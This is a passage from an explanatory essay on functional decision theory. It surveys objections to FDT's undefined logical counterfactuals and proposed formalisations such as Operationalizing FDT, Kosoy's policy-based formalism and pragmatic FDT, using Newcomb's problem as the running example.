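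A researcher cannot do this to a function node. If f returns "one box" on input x, it does so in every trial, so she can't assign it "two boxes" in half of them. She can change something related to f, but then she is testing a different arrow:

- If she makes the agent's hand take both boxes after the predictor has left, the prediction stays the same. This tests the effect of the act.
- If she rewrites the agent's program before the predictor examines it, the prediction changes. This tests the effect of the program, which is an ordinary physical cause.
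- If she rewrites the program of one of two twins who have no shared history, the other twin carries on as before. The altered twin now computes a different function, so the result doesn't show what would happen if their shared function had a different output.

An experimenter can also vary the input. If the predictor's answers match the agent's choices across thousands of varied problems, the predictor is probably tracking the agent's reasoning and not her eye colour. But these matches are evidence about the outputs that f actually has. An FDT agent needs to know what the predictor would have said about a given input if f had returned something else, and nobody has described an experiment that would reveal this.

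Causes come before their effects, so the dates of two events can rule out one direction for an arrow between them. Timing can't be used this way for a function's output. Schwarz points out that we understand how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time, but "this function returns this output" has no time or place.

CDT's hypotheticals are not completely settled. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* that philosophers have several interpretations of "imaging", the operation that many versions of CDT use to suppose an act. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Pearl has given a compelling account of how to discover causes. They say that nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and they are unsure whether anyone can do it within Pearl's framework.

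Abram Demski questions whether causal arrows are easier to find than logical ones. In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. Whenever the robot changes its move, so does the copy. Demski suggests that the robot would more easily conclude that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers and are causally independent.

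This is plausible, but Demski admits that the robot would reach FDT's graph by accident. It would use methods designed for physical causes and treat its uncertainty about mathematics as uncertainty about the physical world. The example also uses an exact copy and many rounds, which makes it much easier than a single encounter with a predictor who reasons differently.

### Near-copies

Exact copies of a function vary together in an FDT agent's hypotheticals. But neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a rule for a predictor with a rough model of the agent, or for a twin who is only similar to her. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it, and they compare such a model to a calculator that might malfunction because of a cosmic ray.

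Malfunctions are easy to represent with a separate variable, like the one for the predictor's accuracy in the graph for Newcomb's problem. A cosmic ray that causes a malfunction is a physical event, so its probability can stay the same when the agent sets her function node.

But suppose the predictor never malfunctions and uses a simpler function, g, which gives the same answer as f on 99% of inputs. Whether g agrees with f on this particular input is then a mathematical fact. When the agent supposes that f has a different output, she must decide what else to change:

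- If she holds the agreement fixed, g's output changes with f's, and she takes one box.
- If she holds g's output fixed, box B is equally likely to be full whichever option she considers, and she takes both boxes.

Both ways of building the hypothetical are consistent with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the agreement between prediction and act fixed in their graph for Newcomb's problem, but they give no rule for when this is correct. EDT and CDT agents don't need such a rule, because an EDT agent only needs to know how often the prediction matches her act, and a CDT agent always holds a past prediction fixed.

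### Initial credences

Yudkowsky and Soares raise the problem of initial credences when they define EDT. If an agent has beliefs about her own choice, her probability distribution P must assign a probability to the output of a procedure that takes P as an input. Her credences affect her choice, and they should also predict it correctly.

This causes the most trouble for CDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with their version of Death in Damascus. Death will be in whichever city he has predicted the agent will be in, and his predictions are perfect. She values surviving at $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. If a CDT agent expects to stay in Damascus, she expects Death to be there and prefers to flee. If she expects to flee, she prefers to stay. Joyce's solution is for her to adopt credences that make her indifferent. If p is her probability of staying, this requires

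(1 − p) × $1,000,000 = p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

so p is 0.5005. An FDT agent sees that she will die in either city and saves the $1,000 by staying.

The FDT agent's credence about her own choice is also easier to make consistent. The intervention overrides the probability she assigns to the output she is setting, so she can work out her choice first and then correct that probability without changing the choice. This isn't enough when her outputs on other observations also matter. There may then be several consistent sets of beliefs, some worse than others, as in the problem of the numbered copies. Equation 4 does not select among them.

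FDT also requires credences about mathematics. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1, but an agent who hasn't finished a calculation is uncertain about its result. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski describes it as significant progress on this problem, but says that it has so far produced only conditional probabilities, which behave more like EDT's hypotheticals than FDT's.

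### Limited computing power

All three theories require more calculation than any real agent can do. MacAskill says in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that he follows none of them, because his brain could not handle the calculations. He relies on rough rules instead.

Approximation raises a further problem for FDT. An agent who approximates EDT or CDT still conditions or intervenes on her own act, but if she approximates FDT, she computes an easier function, h, and a predictor who studies her will predict h. The node in equation 4 stands for the output of the exact calculation, which she never performs. She could put h on the node instead, but she would then need to know which other agents' approximations are similar enough to h to vary with it. A bounded agent therefore needs to solve the problem of near-copies even if everyone around her is trying to follow FDT.

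### MacAskill's calculators

The problem of near-copies assumes that we can at least recognise exact copies, which MacAskill denies in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He describes a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336.

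If the minus sign has its usual meaning in the foreign land, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then negates the sum, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill holds that, physically, neither description is more correct than the other. The same would be true of a predictor who simulates the agent, so whether FDT recommends one box or two would depend on an arbitrary interpretation of the simulation.

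MacAskill thinks the best reply would be a theory of when a physical process carries out a given computation. But most such theories require only that its physical states can be matched with the steps of the computation, and a process can usually be matched with many computations. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. An FDT agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her decision, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to which boxes she should take.

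One commenter replies that the two calculators are "clearly isomorphic", meaning that a fixed relabelling turns the outputs of one into the outputs of the other. If the agent's simulation answers in French, she can pair "one box" with "une boîte" and "two boxes" with "deux boîtes", and compare the pairs. A comment on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* makes a similar point about a twin whose program is in another programming language. If the agent can prove that translation never changes a program's behaviour, she can suppose that she cooperates and work out from this what her twin will do.

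This is a good answer to the calculator example, because equation 4 requires an arrow even if the two devices don't run the same algorithm. The foreign display depends on the sum on either interpretation, so if the sum were 7337, the display would show −7337. The agent can therefore draw the same graph without deciding what the minus sign means.

The economy example is harder to answer in this way. With enough freedom to choose the relabelling, almost anything complicated can be matched with almost anything else, so some relabellings must be ruled out. Demski agrees that a satisfactory theory must exclude such cases, and calls this one of the main obstacles to finding one. He still thinks there are facts about which computations a physical process carries out, partly because he believes that whether an organism is suffering depends on them. People who share his view of the mind therefore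 have a reason to look for a theory, but an FDT agent can't use that view to draw her graph.

### The charge that FDT is too undefined to assess

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) combines these objections to argue that FDT is not yet a theory. According to the post, without an account of how different functions depend on each other, and of when two processes run the same algorithm, FDT is only "a collection of suggestions" and nobody can derive what it recommends in any situation.

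The post also describes a puzzle about a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player has been psychologically identical to the agent at every moment until now, and defects. If the agent should defect too, the two seem to be running the same algorithm, which is a reason to cooperate. But if she cooperates, they must be running different algorithms, which is a reason to defect. In equation 4's terms, the puzzle makes the presence of an arrow depend on the other player's actual choice. A graph has to represent what the players' choices depend on before the agent compares her options, and a shared past doesn't determine that.

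Given P and G, equation 4 yields a definite action, so the claim that FDT has no verdicts is too strong. The post makes an exception for predictors who run an exact simulation. It also argues that FDT gives terrible advice in MacAskill's Bomb case, which can be true only if FDT gives some advice there. The objections do show that two people can accept equation 4, agree on every observable fact about a predictor and still disagree about what FDT recommends.

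Demski had already conceded part of this in his replies to MacAskill. As he understands it, FDT was an umbrella term for the decision theories MIRI's researchers were developing, and its vagueness was partly deliberate. He points to updateless decision theory as a more concrete example, because it needs no suppositions about functions for single-player problems with fully specified probabilities. But this doesn't cover problems with several players or uncertainty about mathematics.

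Demski also said that the lack of a definition for logical counterfactuals would seem damning if some other approach could avoid the problem, but he argued that none could. Since physics is mathematics, he said, a CDT agent who imagines a different physical event is also imagining a different mathematical fact. Another commenter objected that a physical system has well-defined counterfactuals, since we can change its state at one moment and calculate what follows. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. EDT still faces a version of the difficulty when an agent can prove what she will do, but CDT's position looks better than he had claimed.

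### *Operationalizing FDT*: arrows from independence

*Operationalizing FDT* tries to define both the graph and the intervention. To intervene, the agent first forgets her observations of everything downstream of her function node, then cuts the connections leading into the node, and finally conditions on the node having the value she is considering.

The post is more tentative about cutting the function node's incoming connections. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, nothing is upstream of the function node, so there would be nothing to cut. *Operationalizing FDT* allows other mathematical facts to be upstream of it. The post illustrates the difference cutting makes with an agent who finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on whether she dies. She keeps her $10 if she cuts the incoming connections, but burns it if she only forgets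 and conditions.

The post defines the graph in terms of conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one of them gives no further information about the other. A causal graph implies a particular pattern of these independences, and some of Pearl's methods infer the arrows from the pattern. The post proposes inferring the dependency graph in the same way from an agent's credences about mathematical facts.

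Newcomb's problem shows how this could work. Suppose the agent has not yet worked out what she will do, and gives her function an 80% chance of returning "one box". She thinks the predictor has a 99% chance of being accurate, whatever the function returns. Her credences then have this pattern:

- The function's output and the predictor's accuracy are independent.
- The prediction depends on the function's output, since it usually matches.
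- The prediction also depends on accuracy. The chance that it is "one box" is 80% if the predictor is accurate this time and 20% if not.

If there is no hidden variable, the graph that fits this pattern has arrows to the prediction from both the function and the predictor's accuracy. An arrow from the prediction to the function would imply that the prediction is independent of the predictor's accuracy, which it isn't. The agent takes one box if her graph has the arrow from her function to the prediction. If the predictor looks only at eye colour and she knows her own, the prediction doesn't vary with her function's output, so she leaves out that arrow and takes both boxes.

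The method is fragile, however. If she had given each output a probability of exactly 50%, the prediction would also have been independent of accuracy, and the arrow could have pointed either way. More generally, different graphs can imply the same independences. The post acknowledges this and expresses the hope that realistic graphs contain enough variables to settle most directions.

A more basic problem is that an agent who already knows her function's output can't learn anything from the test, since nothing can be correlated with a fact she is certain of. The post suggests three ways around this:

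- She could return to an earlier state of her world-model, or erase the arguments that led her to the answer.
- If she uses logical induction, she could use the probabilities from an earlier stage of the calculation.
- She could compare proofs instead of credences. Two facts would count as related if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than their two shortest proofs added up, because the proofs then share some steps. The post would extend this to informal arguments.

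Comparing proofs works even for facts the agent already knows. But one commenter objects that it can detect only positive relationships, because having a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove. The sharing of steps between proofs is also symmetrical, so it can't by itself determine which way an arrow points.

The post does not specify which of these methods to use or how to forget a mathematical fact while remembering how it relates to others. Its recipe also starts with the agent's intuitive guess at the graph, which she revises until it passes the independence tests. The post says that a proper formalisation would eliminate this step. The current recipe can expose some mistakes in a graph, but two agents' different guesses may both pass the tests.

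### Kosoy's formalism: a belief for each policy

In 2025, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, presented a formalism that does not use a graph. It consists of a set of possible histories, a set of policies, and, for each policy, the subset of histories in which the agent's behaviour is consistent with that policy. An FDT problem is a mapping from each policy to a probability distribution over the histories consistent with it. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss, or equivalently the highest expected utility.

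In Newcomb's problem, there are four histories, one for each combination of act and box. The distributions are:

| History | If the policy is "one box" | If the policy is "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| One box, B full | 0.99 | 0 |
| One box, B empty | 0.01 | 0 |
| Two boxes, B full | 0 | 0.01 |
| Two boxes, B empty | 0 | 0.99 |

The expected utilities are again $990,000 and $11,000. But a mapping that gives "full" the same probability under both policies also satisfies the definition, and with it the agent takes both boxes. The formalism requires only that the agent behave as the policy says, so it doesn't restrict the prediction. The mapping contains all the information that the dependency graph was meant to provide, and Kosoy says it is unclear how to give these logical counterfactuals a strict meaning.

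The formalism is more informative about which features make a problem unusual. Kosoy calls a problem "formally causal" if any two policies give the same probability to every history consistent with both. A policy can then affect the probability of a history only by making the agent act differently in it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition trivially, because no history is consistent with both one-boxing and two-boxing.

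The transparent version of Newcomb's problem does not meet this condition. Suppose the agent always takes both boxes if she sees that box B is empty, and the predictor is 99% accurate. The history in which she sees an empty box is consistent with either policy for a full box, but its probability is 0.01 if she would take one box on seeing it full and 0.99 if she would take both. Her policy for a full box therefore changes the probability that she sees an empty one, which is why it matters whether an agent uses her prior credences.

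Kosoy uses FDT mainly as a standard for judging another theory, disambiguative decision theory. In that theory, an agent has one ambiguous belief, roughly a set of probability distributions, that leaves her own policy open. She gets the hypothetical for a policy by removing the parts of the belief in which she does not follow that policy. Kosoy argues that this assumes much less than FDT does, because an agent could learn such a belief from experience.

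She also proves that the two theories agree on a large class of problems if the agent faces the problem enough times. The class includes counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail, but not the transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor. In that problem, an agent that would take both boxes never sees the large box full, so its actions don't distinguish it from an agent that would take only one box. Adding a small chance that the predictor fills the large box anyway brings the problem into the class.

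### Pragmatic FDT

A proposal from July 2026, pragmatic FDT or p-FDT, replaces the graph with a search for processes that match the agent's own. She makes a decision in four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and its expected utility. This is her baseline.
2. She looks for relabellings that would turn her decision process into some other process in the world, such as a predictor's simulation.
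3. For each relabelling, she finds the policy with the highest expected utility, assuming that her choice also sets the matching process. She weights this by the probability that the relabelling is true, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as CDT says.
4. If some policy beats the baseline, she follows the best one. If none does, she does what CDT recommends.

If f is her decision process and φ is an invertible relabelling, a matching process has the form φ∘f∘φ⁻¹. It translates its input into her terms, does what she would do, and translates the result back. MacAskill's calculators match in this sense whatever the minus sign means. A relabelling can also be partial. Two negotiators from the same culture might match only in how they respond to a low offer, which is enough if the decision is about a low offer.

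The agent looks for likely matches using ordinary methods, such as comparing source code and testing both processes on many inputs to see whether their outputs ever differ. If someone claims to be a predictor, the agent can use randomised trials to check whether the predictor is relying on a gene or some other superficial sign. She only needs matches she can exploit, so she can ignore a supposed match with the US economy unless someone shows her how to profit from it.

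In Newcomb's problem, let c be her credence that the predictor's process matches hers, and let p be the probability that CDT's calculation gives to a full box. The values to compare are:

- one-boxing: c × $990,000 + (1 − c) × p × $1,000,000;
- the baseline, two-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

If p is 0.01, as it would be for someone who expects to take both boxes, the baseline is worth $11,000. One-boxing is then better if c is above 1 in 980. Levinstein and Soares's formula for several graphs gives the same threshold.

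But if she knows that she follows p-FDT and expects to take one box, she is 99% sure that box B is full, so the baseline is worth $991,000. One-boxing is worth only $990,000 even if she is certain of the match, so she takes both boxes. With c at 1, one-boxing beats the baseline only if p is below 0.989. Expecting to one-box therefore gives her a reason not to. Equation 4 avoids this kind of instability, and the proposal could too if she also calculated the value of two-boxing on the assumption that the predictor's process matches hers.

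It is also hard to say what makes a relabelling true. If a relabelling is true when the two processes give matching outputs on every input, the agent can gather evidence for it by testing. But two processes can match on every input she tries and differ on the one she now faces, so she has to decide whether the other process would still have matched if her own output had been different. p-FDT assumes that it would with probability c, which she has to estimate by common sense.
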